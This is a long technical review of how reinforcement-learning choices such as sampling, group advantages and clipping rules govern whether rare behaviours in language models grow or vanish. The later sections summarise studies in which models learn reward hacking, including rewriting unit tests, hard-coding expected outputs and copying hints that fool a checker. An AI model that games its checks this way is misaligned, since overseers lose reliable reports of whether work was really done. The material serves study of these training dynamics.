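A behaviour can be rare because of a single rare token. Suppose a model nearly always solves geometry problems with coordinates, but begins one solution in a thousand with the word "Reflect". Once it has written that word, the rest of the solution may be as predictable as any other text. The whole solution is then rare only because its first token has a probability of 0.001. An unsafe answer can be rare for the same reason, if the model usually opens with a refusal but complies once it has written a different first word.

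A behaviour can be rare without containing any rare token. If a solution depends on ten choices and the model makes each with probability 0.5, the solution appears about once in 1,024 attempts. Many rare tokens only change the wording, as when the model writes "whence" instead of its usual "so".

Token-level clipping restrains the "Reflect" solution much more than the other one. With an upper limit of 1.2, the probability of "Reflect" can rise from 0.001 to 0.0012 in one round of sampling, which makes that solution 1.2 times as likely. In the other solution, the probability of each of the ten choices can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the whole solution about 6.2 times as likely. GSPO limits the sum of the log-ratios instead, so it would allow both solutions the same overall increase if they had the same length.

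### Sampling

Reinforcement learning can directly reward or penalise only what the model writes during training. If a behaviour appears in a response with probability p, a group of G responses has a 1 − (1 − p)^G chance of containing it at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses, this chance is 1.6% in a group of 16 and 6.2% in a group of 64.

A behaviour that can occur on any prompt, such as checking an answer twice, is much more likely to appear. A batch of 100 prompts with 16 rollouts each would contain it about 80% of the time. A method that works for only one problem has a 1.6% chance of appearing each time training returns to that problem. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes more generally that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function ever evaluates.

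Restricting sampling to the most probable tokens can exclude a rare behaviour from both training and tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-parameter model with nucleus sampling, which in this case kept only the most probable tokens that together held 99% of the probability. The company chose this because a single unlikely token can derail a long task. If one rival token held at least 99% of the probability, "Reflect" would never appear in a rollout. Tokens outside the nucleus also get no direct gradient.

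Reflection AI faced the sampling problem when it wanted its model to decline questions it could not answer. The model rarely declined at first, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. The company therefore started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. In 66% of those examples, the answer was an abstention. The company then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose responses all got the same reward.

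### The advantage

Once a rare behaviour appears, its advantage depends on how the other responses in the group did. If the response that shows it is the only success among 16, the group's mean score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so that response's advantage is about 3.9. Each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. The large advantage partly offsets the behaviour's rarity.

The same response gets an advantage of 1 if 8 of the 16 are right, 0.26 if 15 are right, and zero if all are. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces an unusual method that works when the usual ones fail, but does not reward the method for being unusual. A single failure alongside 15 successes has an advantage of −3.9, so training strongly discourages a rare bad behaviour, provided the scoring procedure marks it as bad.

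### Clipping

Clipping can then limit how far the deciding token's probability rises. If that probability were multiplied by the upper limit exactly once per batch, it would take 38 batches to go from 0.0001 to 0.1 with a limit of 1.2, and 28 with a limit of 1.28.

These figures are idealised, because the ratio can overshoot its limit or, with a small learning rate, never reach it.

The least realistic assumption is that every batch contains the behaviour. At a probability of 0.0001, only about 15% of batches of 1,600 rollouts contain it. If the token rises to its limit only in batches where the behaviour appears and succeeds, the expected time grows from 38 to about 67 batches with the lower limit, and from 28 to about 50 with the higher one. Clip-higher still shortens the expected time by about a quarter. A method that works on only a single problem would take an average of about 625 groups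 of 16 rollouts just to appear once.

### A growth rule from real training runs

Reflection AI combined sampling and advantage in a rule for how a behaviour's prevalence changes. In each batch, the behaviour's log-weight, which plays the same role as a token's logit, changes by

κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is their mean advantage, and κη is a constant for the training recipe.

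Suppose the behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives within a group. Its mean advantage is then g(1 − π), while that of the alternatives is −gπ. Multiplying each by its share of the rollouts gives two equal changes in opposite directions. The log-odds of the behaviour, log[π/(1 − π)], therefore change by about

2κηg × π(1 − π)

per batch. A positive g makes the behaviour more common and a negative g makes it less common.

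The factor π greatly slows the growth of a rare behaviour. With the same g throughout, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.0001 takes about 105 times as long to reach 0.1 as one that starts at 0.01. About 99% of that time is spent getting from 0.0001 to 0.01. The factor also slows the decline of a rare behaviour that training penalises, because the behaviour appears less often as it declines. The fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 100 times as long as the fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

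The rule describes average growth and does not account for clipping. In an actual run, a very rare behaviour gets no direct update in most batches and a large one when it appears. Clipping can limit these occasional large updates, so it may slow the behaviour's growth even when the average growth per batch is far below the clipping limit.

To test the approach, Reflection AI fitted κη on one completed run and reused it for others. A companion formula predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups. Across 318 runs, its predictions for the separate components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling.

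The test of the rule for behaviours was less demanding. The rule predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and the company used these predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce habits such as heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting.

The method would be hard to apply to rare behaviours because it estimates their starting prevalence from a few dozen groups. In 30 groups of 16 responses, a behaviour with a probability of 0.001 per response would not appear at all 62% of the time.

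### Starting prevalence and luck

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a toy model in which a policy chooses among three actions. Two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. At each step, an action's logit changes by its probability times its advantage. The two good actions always have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more probable gets the larger update, and its lead grows.

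The table applies the model's exact gradient to two methods that always succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Stage of training | Common method | Rare method | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| half of attempts succeed | 47.1% | 2.9% | 50% |
| 99% of attempts succeed | 98.4% | 0.6% | 1% |

Both methods become more likely at first as failures become less likely. Probability then shifts from the rare method to the common one, and the rare method ends below its starting probability even though it is equally good. The model has no clipping, so a method can become rarer in this way under any clipping rule.

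Reflection AI's rule predicts that a behaviour with no reward advantage stays at its original prevalence. That holds when the only alternative is equally good. In Geodesic's model, the policy also produces failures, and training replaces more of them with the common method than with the rare one.

Geodesic also ran the model with small groups of sampled actions instead of the exact gradient. When the two good actions started out equally likely, runs ended with very different mixtures of them, depending on which action appeared in the early samples. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

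A small experiment with a real model had similarly varied results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times using GRPO with a group size of 16. All runs used the same prompts in the same order, and the reward came from the model's ratings of its own answers, requested in one of two ways. The model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 before training, but afterwards its claimed identities ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and because the model rated itself, the reward could change along with the behaviour. Runs rewarded by a fixed answer checker would probably diverge less.

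A behaviour that earns less reward than another can still spread first if it starts out more common. Geodesic gave honest attempts at a task an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, and gave a hack that always worked a reward of 1. If honest attempts start at 5%, the hack starts at 1%, and all other responses earn 0, the average reward is 0.05. The first update on each behaviour is its starting share multiplied by its reward minus the average. This gives 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for honest attempts, about four times the hack's 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095.

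This lead doesn't last, because when nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts have an advantage near zero while the hack still has about +0.2. With enough training, the policy in this model always moves to the hack. With small groups, it sometimes learns the hack early because a few samples happened to contain it.

In the model in *Physics of RL*, a general habit that starts out rare can still come to dominate if training includes enough different tasks. The habit, reasoning about how to obtain reward, competes with skills specific to each task, but reinforcing it on one task also makes it more common on others. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that the effects from different tasks add up and that the habit and the task-specific skills develop independently.

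Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training systems. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits before they can design remedies that fix their cause.

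### Clipping is blind to content

The standard clipping rule uses only a token's probability ratio and the sign of its advantage to decide whether the token keeps its gradient. It doesn't take into account what the response does. Suppose one rare response contains an original proof and another passes a programming test by hard-coding the expected outputs. If each depends on a token with a probability of 0.0001 and each is the only success in its group, they get the same advantage and the same clipping limit. Symmetric clipping slows the growth of both equally, and clip-higher raises the limit equally for both.

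Developers can separate the two responses through the reward. In Reflection AI's runs, a separate judge model examined solutions that had passed their tests, and the system cancelled the correctness score of any solution the judge flagged as reward hacking. But cancelling the score does not always make the hack less likely. If the other 15 responses in the group failed, the hack now scores about the same as they do, so its advantage is close to zero apart from a small length penalty. Its advantage is strongly negative only if most of the other responses succeeded.

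Symmetric clipping applies the same rule whatever the content, but it can still affect discoveries and exploits differently because they may be spread over tokens in different ways. An exploit that needs one very unusual command can become only 1.2 times as likely per round, while a proof that needs ten moderately unusual steps can become 6.2 times as likely. Clipping would therefore slow whichever kind of behaviour more often depends on a single rare token, and the formula alone isn't enough to determine which kind that is.

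### Growth without being sampled

The calculations so far assume that a behaviour changes mainly when the model produces it. But all responses share the same weights, so rewarding one response can make another more or less likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this effect in an equation for the probability of a response. The relative change in response i is proportional to an average, over the responses j that the policy might produce, of

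(coupling between i and j) × (advantage of j) × (probability ratio of j).

The coupling measures how much an update on response j changes the probability of response i. A response can therefore become more likely without ever being sampled if training rewards other responses that are positively coupled to it, and less likely if training penalises them.

Reflection AI saw both useful and unwanted examples of such spread. Its model's score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a part of the run with no search or browsing tasks. In another run, some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company reduced this by penalising such questions in those conversations, which again required a change to the reward.

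Broader traits can also spread beyond the training domains. OpenAI reports that training models to behave well in some domains improved their behaviour in domains outside the training. It also cites earlier research in which models trained on narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated settings. Shared weights may also help explain how a model overcomes the sampling problem on difficult tasks. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more samples.

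Clipping has little control over this indirect growth because it applies only to tokens in the rollouts. If training on programming tasks makes a shortcut more likely on legal questions, and no rollout contains a legal question, the system never computes a ratio for the shortcut there. If legal questions appear in a later batch, the sampling policy already includes the increase, so the ratio starts at 1. The shortcut could have become a hundred times as common on legal questions without clipping ever acting on it there.

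For the same reason, removing a rare token's gradient does not guarantee that the behaviour stops growing. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how supervised fine-tuning produces unwanted traits, such as confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples from the training data did not remove these traits, but training on a different model's answers to the same prompts did. Clipping resembles dropping the examples because it removes one source of the update and leaves related ones in place.

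The clipping rule treats a discovery and an exploit alike, but a behaviour's content still affects its growth because responses share weights, so training on one also changes the probability of related ones. An exploit related to many rewarded shortcuts can keep growing as training reinforces those shortcuts, even after clipping has removed its own gradient, while an isolated discovery depends much more on its own appearances in the rollouts. An unusual method that shares most of its steps with common solutions would get the same help as the exploit.

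## Do looser limits help models keep or find unusual reasoning strategies?

When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, their model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), but its average attempt was no better. Pass@k does not measure how many methods a model uses, though researchers often treat a gain in it as a gain in variety. A model can solve more problems without using more methods, and it can still solve as many after losing most of its methods.

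### Four measures of novelty

| Measure | What an increase shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| entropy | next-token probabilities are more spread out | whether the extra options are useful, or only change the wording |
| variety of text | responses differ in wording or form | whether they solve the problem in different ways |
| pass@k | more problems have at least one success in k attempts | whether the successful attempts differ from each other |
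| new solution methods | the trained model uses methods missing from the starting model's samples | whether a larger sample from the starting model would contain them |

The last measure is the most direct, but it is the least used because someone has to define what counts as a strategy and classify every solution. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) does this for database queries, where software can identify the strategy from the query's structure. For example, one query may join two tables while another filters through a nested subquery. If c of n sampled queries are correct and use a given strategy, the chance that k queries drawn at random from the n include at least one of those c is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing this over all strategies gives U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies in k samples.

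Two of the tested training methods had almost the same pass@128 (73.7% and 74.8%) but produced 6.2 and 9.1 correct strategies per question, a difference that pass@k does not measure.

### Does training remove methods or add them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

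As GRPO training continued, a 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate on average but solved fewer of the held-out problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while the share of problems it solved at least once (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, another trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

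Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model's lower entropy does not fully explain the gap in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

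They conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's distribution. The direct evidence is more limited than the pass@k curves. On two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's responses, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The base model assigned these responses quite high probability. But an average hides a single unlikely step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token with a probability of 0.001, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.7%.

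By contrast, according to a summary by Abdulsalam and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *ProRL* combined clip-higher with a KL penalty, so the result does not show how much the looser clipping limit contributed. The penalty's effect is also uncertain, since a small one lowered pass@128 in Yue's experiments.

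*KARL* (2026), a report on training agents for knowledge tasks, found that the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. This is a large gain, but 16 attempts are too few to rebut Yue and colleagues, whose base models often overtook the trained models only with more attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide better evidence of new methods, because they could check every step in each solution. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a string to a single letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 11,000, though not necessarily at zero. After training, it solved problems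 at these levels within 16 attempts.

It did so by combining several rules into one valid step. These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500, so a short run would not have shown them. Models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row in earlier training did not reliably develop combined steps, even when they had seen as many reductions overall.

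The group repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the one-step method, and every success used a valid combined step. It also applied one kind of simplification that training had never demonstrated or required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. But in both experiments, the token limit ruled out the familiar method on the hard problems. Ordinary training seldom gives a new method such a clear advantage.

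Moussa and colleagues found that models mostly lost strategies when trained on database queries, where several methods earn the same reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with GRPO and, separately, with three methods meant to preserve variety or improve pass@k. All four trained models kept only 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies on the main benchmark. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the comparison used 128 samples per question, which can miss a rare strategy the model still has. Even the unchanged base model would repeat a strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 in only 63% of new batches of that size.

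The losses matter in practice when a question has two valid readings. The base model produced correct queries for both readings 37.0% of the time in 128 samples, compared with 4.2% for the GRPO model. After training, the model sometimes relied on a method that the base model had rarely used.

The paper's own remedy is to collect varied correct queries from the base model and train the model to imitate them throughout GRPO. This retained 62% of the strategies. Imitating the same collection only before GRPO left 3.0 strategies per question, the same as GRPO alone.

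The 2026 results therefore contradict the general claim that reinforcement learning only reweights complete solutions the base model already produces. A model can build a new method from familiar parts when the task requires one. When an existing method already earns full reward, alternatives still usually disappear.

### Why does GRPO reinforce likely answers?

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied the problem in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. GRPO improved the model's results at up to 16 attempts but worsened them at large numbers of attempts.

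To find out why, they sorted the correct proofs for 800 training problems by their probability before training, then checked which had become more likely after training. GRPO often raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely, a pattern the group calls rank bias.

Rank bias hurts pass@k because success at large k usually depends on rare solutions. Suppose training makes the correct solutions to a problem 1.2 times as likely. If their combined probability was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 hardly changes. If it was one half, pass@1 rises by 10 points, while pass@512 hardly changes because it was already almost 100%.

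He and colleagues point out that GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely answers, since the same relative increase in probability counts equally for a rare proof and a common one. They suggest that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely answers, but they did not test other optimisers. In Geodesic's three-action model, a common method crowds out an equally good rare one under the exact gradient, which offers another explanation.

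Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for likely proofs. A correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

where G is the number of proofs in the group and the likeliest has rank 0. With 32 proofs, the likeliest earns 0.75 if it is correct and the least likely earns 0.99. A wrong proof still earns 0.

When most proofs in a group are correct, this can make an update lower a correct proof's probability instead of raising it. If only the least likely of 32 proofs is wrong, the average reward is about 0.84. The likeliest proof earns less than that, so it gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. This may explain why the number of unique proofs fell early in one run and later recovered.

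The table shows how many of 9,600 theorems each version solved during a single pass through the training data, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7,707 |
| ordinary GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 3 | 8,006 |
| unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

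A separate run with only the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large k but brought no substantial gain, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement. In a larger run, the full recipe raised pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's own trained prover. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, DeepSeek's prover scored 51.2% and the model trained with the full recipe scored 50.6%.

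According to He and colleagues, the extra updates may help because the first one pushes likely proofs past the upper clipping limit, which leaves later updates to work on the rare proofs. In that account, clipping helps rare proofs, whereas MiniMax found that rare tokens hit the limit first and missed the later updates. Both could be right, since one account concerns whole proofs and the other single tokens. But in their Lean experiments, He and colleagues did not record which proofs lost their gradient or repeat the runs without clipping. Extra updates also lengthened training, and four per batch made it unstable.

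### Penalties that strengthen the dominant answer

Penalising wrong answers can also narrow a policy. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine what they call the squeezing effect, in which penalising a rare answer mainly raises the probability of the answer that is already most likely.

This follows from the logit updates described earlier, in which a penalty on one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third appears in a bad response. One update penalizing the third token, with ηA = −0.1, changes the probabilities to about 0.908, 0.084 and 0.008. The dominant token gains 0.008, and about four-fifths of that comes from the second token, which was not in the response.

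Clipping limits this effect. A second push of the same size would take the penalised token's ratio to about 0.70, below the usual lower limit of 0.8, and clipping would then block further pushes on that sample until the next round. This agrees with Park's finding that the lower limit raises entropy, and is a reason to be careful about loosening that limit.

SPS alternates GRPO with stages that train the model to imitate some of its own rollouts, favouring those to which it assigns low probability. These can include wrong answers, because the aim is to spread probability out again. The table averages the published pass@128 scores over five mathematics competitions with 150 problems in total, so one percentage point is 1.5 problems.

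| Model and training questions | Base | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 3,000 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 5,000 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10,000 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, 3,000 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, 5,000 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
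| 7 billion parameters, 10,000 | 34.7 | 47.3 | 42.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |

SPS had the highest average in five of the six settings, often by only a few problems, but it did not consistently score highest on individual competitions. The experiment did not measure whether probability moved away from dominant answers as intended. The imitation stages also used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than GRPO's.

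Every method improved the larger model's pass@128, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues. But the larger base model scored below the smaller one, so it may have failed for simple reasons, such as badly formatted answers, that training could easily fix.

### Useful rare tokens and noise

Protecting every rare token would also protect mistakes. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to separate useful rare tokens from noise. They use the term "reasoning sparks" for words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" when the model generates them at low probability, and they count irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" as noise.

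Under GRPO, the model kept writing the sparks but came to use them mostly where they were already highly probable, as a fixed habit instead of a real choice between continuations. Adding an entropy bonus made noise words more common and training worse. In a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it.

Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the sparks were on average more probable than the noise words throughout training. The group's method, Lp-Reg, uses this difference. It treats a token as noise if its probability is at most 2% of the likeliest token's. It then adds a penalty for eliminating plausible tokens, which applies only when the sampled token

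- is among the least probable 0.5% or 1% of tokens in the batch,
- is above the noise threshold, and
- comes from a response with a negative advantage.

Without the noise filter, accuracy collapsed and entropy rose sharply. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens in the same way also failed. Many of those tokens were notation such as "sqrt", which is further evidence that high entropy is a poor sign of useful exploration.

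With one update per round, Lp-Reg raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 52.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 57.4% to 60.2% in a 14-billion-parameter one. These scores show better training but not that the models found new methods. The researchers chose the spark words by their apparent role and did not check whether writing "wait" led to a different solution.

The filter would also miss the rarest strategies. In the earlier geometry example, "Reflect" had a probability of 0.001. If one other token held nearly all the remaining probability, the threshold would be about 0.02 and Lp-Reg would treat "Reflect" as noise. Probability alone can separate plausible tokens from implausible ones on average, but it cannot identify an unlikely token that begins an excellent strategy.

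### How much of the narrowing comes from clipping?

Narrowing can occur without clipping. In the Lean experiments, ordinary GRPO made one update per batch, so clipping had almost no effect, but rank bias still appeared and results at large k fell. Lp-Reg's gains with one update per round also suggest that penalties alone can suppress useful rare tokens.

Clipping has more effect when a system reuses each batch many times, as in Park's runs. But pass@32 tended to decline in those runs even without the upper limit, so the limit cannot have been the only cause.

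Comparisons of complete training recipes suggest that a looser upper limit does not reliably help. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms. On held-out problems, pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model, 68.3% for GRPO, and 67.0% for DAPO, which includes clip-higher. Three of the other algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model. In Huo's runs, DAPO beat GRPO by 3 to 6 points in the small model and trailed it by 4 to 5 in the larger one. DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its clip, so these results cannot isolate the effect of clip-higher.

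Running more updates per round has mixed effects. Extra updates improved pass@k in Lean, but in Huang's 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO's average accuracy fell from 57.4% with one update per round to 51.1% with eight. Clip-higher with eight updates reached 56.2%. A tight upper limit may therefore cause some of the damage from reusing rollouts, although this comparison measured accuracy, not variety.

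Reward and sampling probably explain more of the narrowing than clipping does. A reward for correctness gives no extra credit for a second method, and a method too rare to appear in the rollouts receives no direct reward. Sampling more helps a little. When Yue's group increased the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A looser upper limit lets a rare method's probability grow faster once the method has appeared and succeeded, but it changes neither the reward nor the need for the method to be sampled first.

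This ranking of causes is still an inference, because no study seems to have changed only the clipping rule and then classified the solution methods. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping but counted solved problems, while Moussa and colleagues classified strategies but compared training methods. A study could easily combine the two designs by training the same model on database queries with an upper limit of 1.2, 1.28 or no upper limit, using several seeds and many updates per round, and counting the strategies each version keeps. To tell which strategies are new, it would also need a much larger sample from the base model, since 128 attempts have about an 88% chance of missing a strategy that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts on average.

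## Do the variants make rare unsafe completions more or less common?

Training makes an unsafe completion more common if the reward function mistakenly rewards it, and rarer if the function penalises it. Clipping can slow both changes, so a looser clipping rule should speed them up.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the same model with GRPO and with CISPO and measured its honesty, which is close to a direct test. But the model was often dishonest before training, so their comparison doesn't test rare completions, and the effect on those can only be inferred from how each rule works.

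### How a rare exploit takes over

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, showed that an exploit can start from a small number of training examples. They posed arithmetic puzzles as two Python files, one for the solution and one for its test. A model could edit both files, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. The models first learned by imitation from 15,599 worked examples written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these examples, fewer than 200, contained a hack.

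After the imitation stage, the models hardly ever hacked, but several learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps of GRPO. One model with 7 billion parameters hacked 96% of the final test problems. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to hack. Even after imitating the same examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept a hacking rate near zero throughout.

In another experiment, Khalifa's group fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained hacks. In all three models, hacking rose more slowly when 5% of the examples contained hacks than when 10% or 20% did. This suggests that, other things being equal, an exploit that starts out more common becomes dominant sooner.

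In practice, other factors can matter more than the starting rate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. One policy that hacked more often before training reached onset much later than another that hacked less. Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached onset at different times.

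Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt could bring forward the onset of hacking. They attribute this to a larger group being more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces. However, they measure onset in steps, and going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt quadruples the data in each step, so the result doesn't show that hacking takes over after fewer total rollouts.

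Hacking also took over sooner when training went from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orders. Deng's group suggests that the hard problems at the end yield few correct answers to compete with hacks. The researchers built a simulator of how hacking spreads, fitted it to a few small runs, and used it to choose four better orders. Under these, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it.

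One of the two loopholes let a program pass by hard-coding the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only the examples, ordinary mistakes were common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually came to dominate.

Models do not always learn to exploit a flaw in their reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on rewards with deliberate flaws. One language model scored each response for quality, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Training on two kinds of task gave eight combinations of task and feature, and the model learned to exploit six of them. It never exploited the bonus for blessings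 when following instructions, or the bonus for a fixed format when answering health questions.

Wang and colleagues suspect that these two features were too rare in their settings for the model to discover in the time available. That fits the sampling argument, but longer runs would be needed to test it. The pattern is clearer among the six exploited features, where shortcuts seem to spread sooner when they don't interfere with doing the task well. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good answers and in the rest during the first 60 steps. The three features that the model exploited first, from steps 68, 91 and 116, had about equal odds of appearing in both. For the two it exploited last, from steps 460 and 478, the odds were only a little over half as high in good answers as in the rest.

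### Why an exploit can grow alongside correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theory that helps to explain this pattern. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. In an idealised version of training, with exact gradients and very small steps, the log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

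p(1 − p)(L + qB).

Here p is the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. B is never negative and measures how much the weight changes that favour hacks differ from those that favour correct answers. L can be positive or negative, and it is positive if the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected responses also favour hacks over correct answers.

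When hacks are common, the term qB helps them gain on correct answers, and this effect strengthens as their share grows. When hacks are very rare, q is close to zero and the outcome depends on L. Whether a rare exploit gains or loses ground then depends on whether training on correct answers favours it more than the correct answers themselves. In simulations of a simple decision problem, correctness kept rising when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers. When they began as 50%, correctness fell even as the reward rose.

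Moya and colleagues also used GRPO to train a small language model to replace six digits according to given rules, producing a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Over 20 rounds, the share of responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of those accepted. These hacks were common from the start because the researchers had trained the model on examples of them, so the run shows a common exploit becoming dominant but not how a rare one becomes common.

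### What does clipping add?

The digit experiment also shows that an exploit can take over without clipping. Each batch supplied at most one gradient step, so clipping could not take effect. *SimHack* and *Countdown-Code* do not report their limits on the ratio, and neither study varied the clipping rule, so their results can't show how much a different rule would have sped up or slowed the spread of hacking.

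The way clipping works suggests that it does little to stop an exploit from starting to grow. If an exploit is the only success in a group of 16, its advantage is about 3.9. Suppose the exploit depends on one token, which has a probability of 0.01 and a single rival, and the step size is the same as in the earlier examples, where an advantage of 1 gave a push of 0.1. A single update then raises the token's probability to about 0.021, a ratio of 2.1, before the clip can act.

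Once a token in a rare exploit reaches the upper clipping limit, GRPO blocks further increases until the next round, even if the system reuses the same rollouts or other rollouts in the round contain the same exploit. CISPO keeps raising the token's probability, and DPPO raises it until it has increased by a set amount, such as 0.15. We can infer that both should spread a rare exploit faster than symmetric clipping does when there are many updates per round. Clip-higher should have a smaller effect in the same direction. With one update per round and no training-inference mismatch, the choice of rule should hardly matter.

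A tighter limit would also slow rare correct answers, since clipping doesn't depend on a response's content. Moya and colleagues proved a more general result about any correction to the update that uses only the training record, which includes the responses, the checker's scores, and the policy's probabilities and gradients. No such correction can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. The proof relies on swapping the labels of the hacks and the correct answers. This leaves the record unchanged, so a correction that suppressed the hacks before the swap would suppress correct answers after it.

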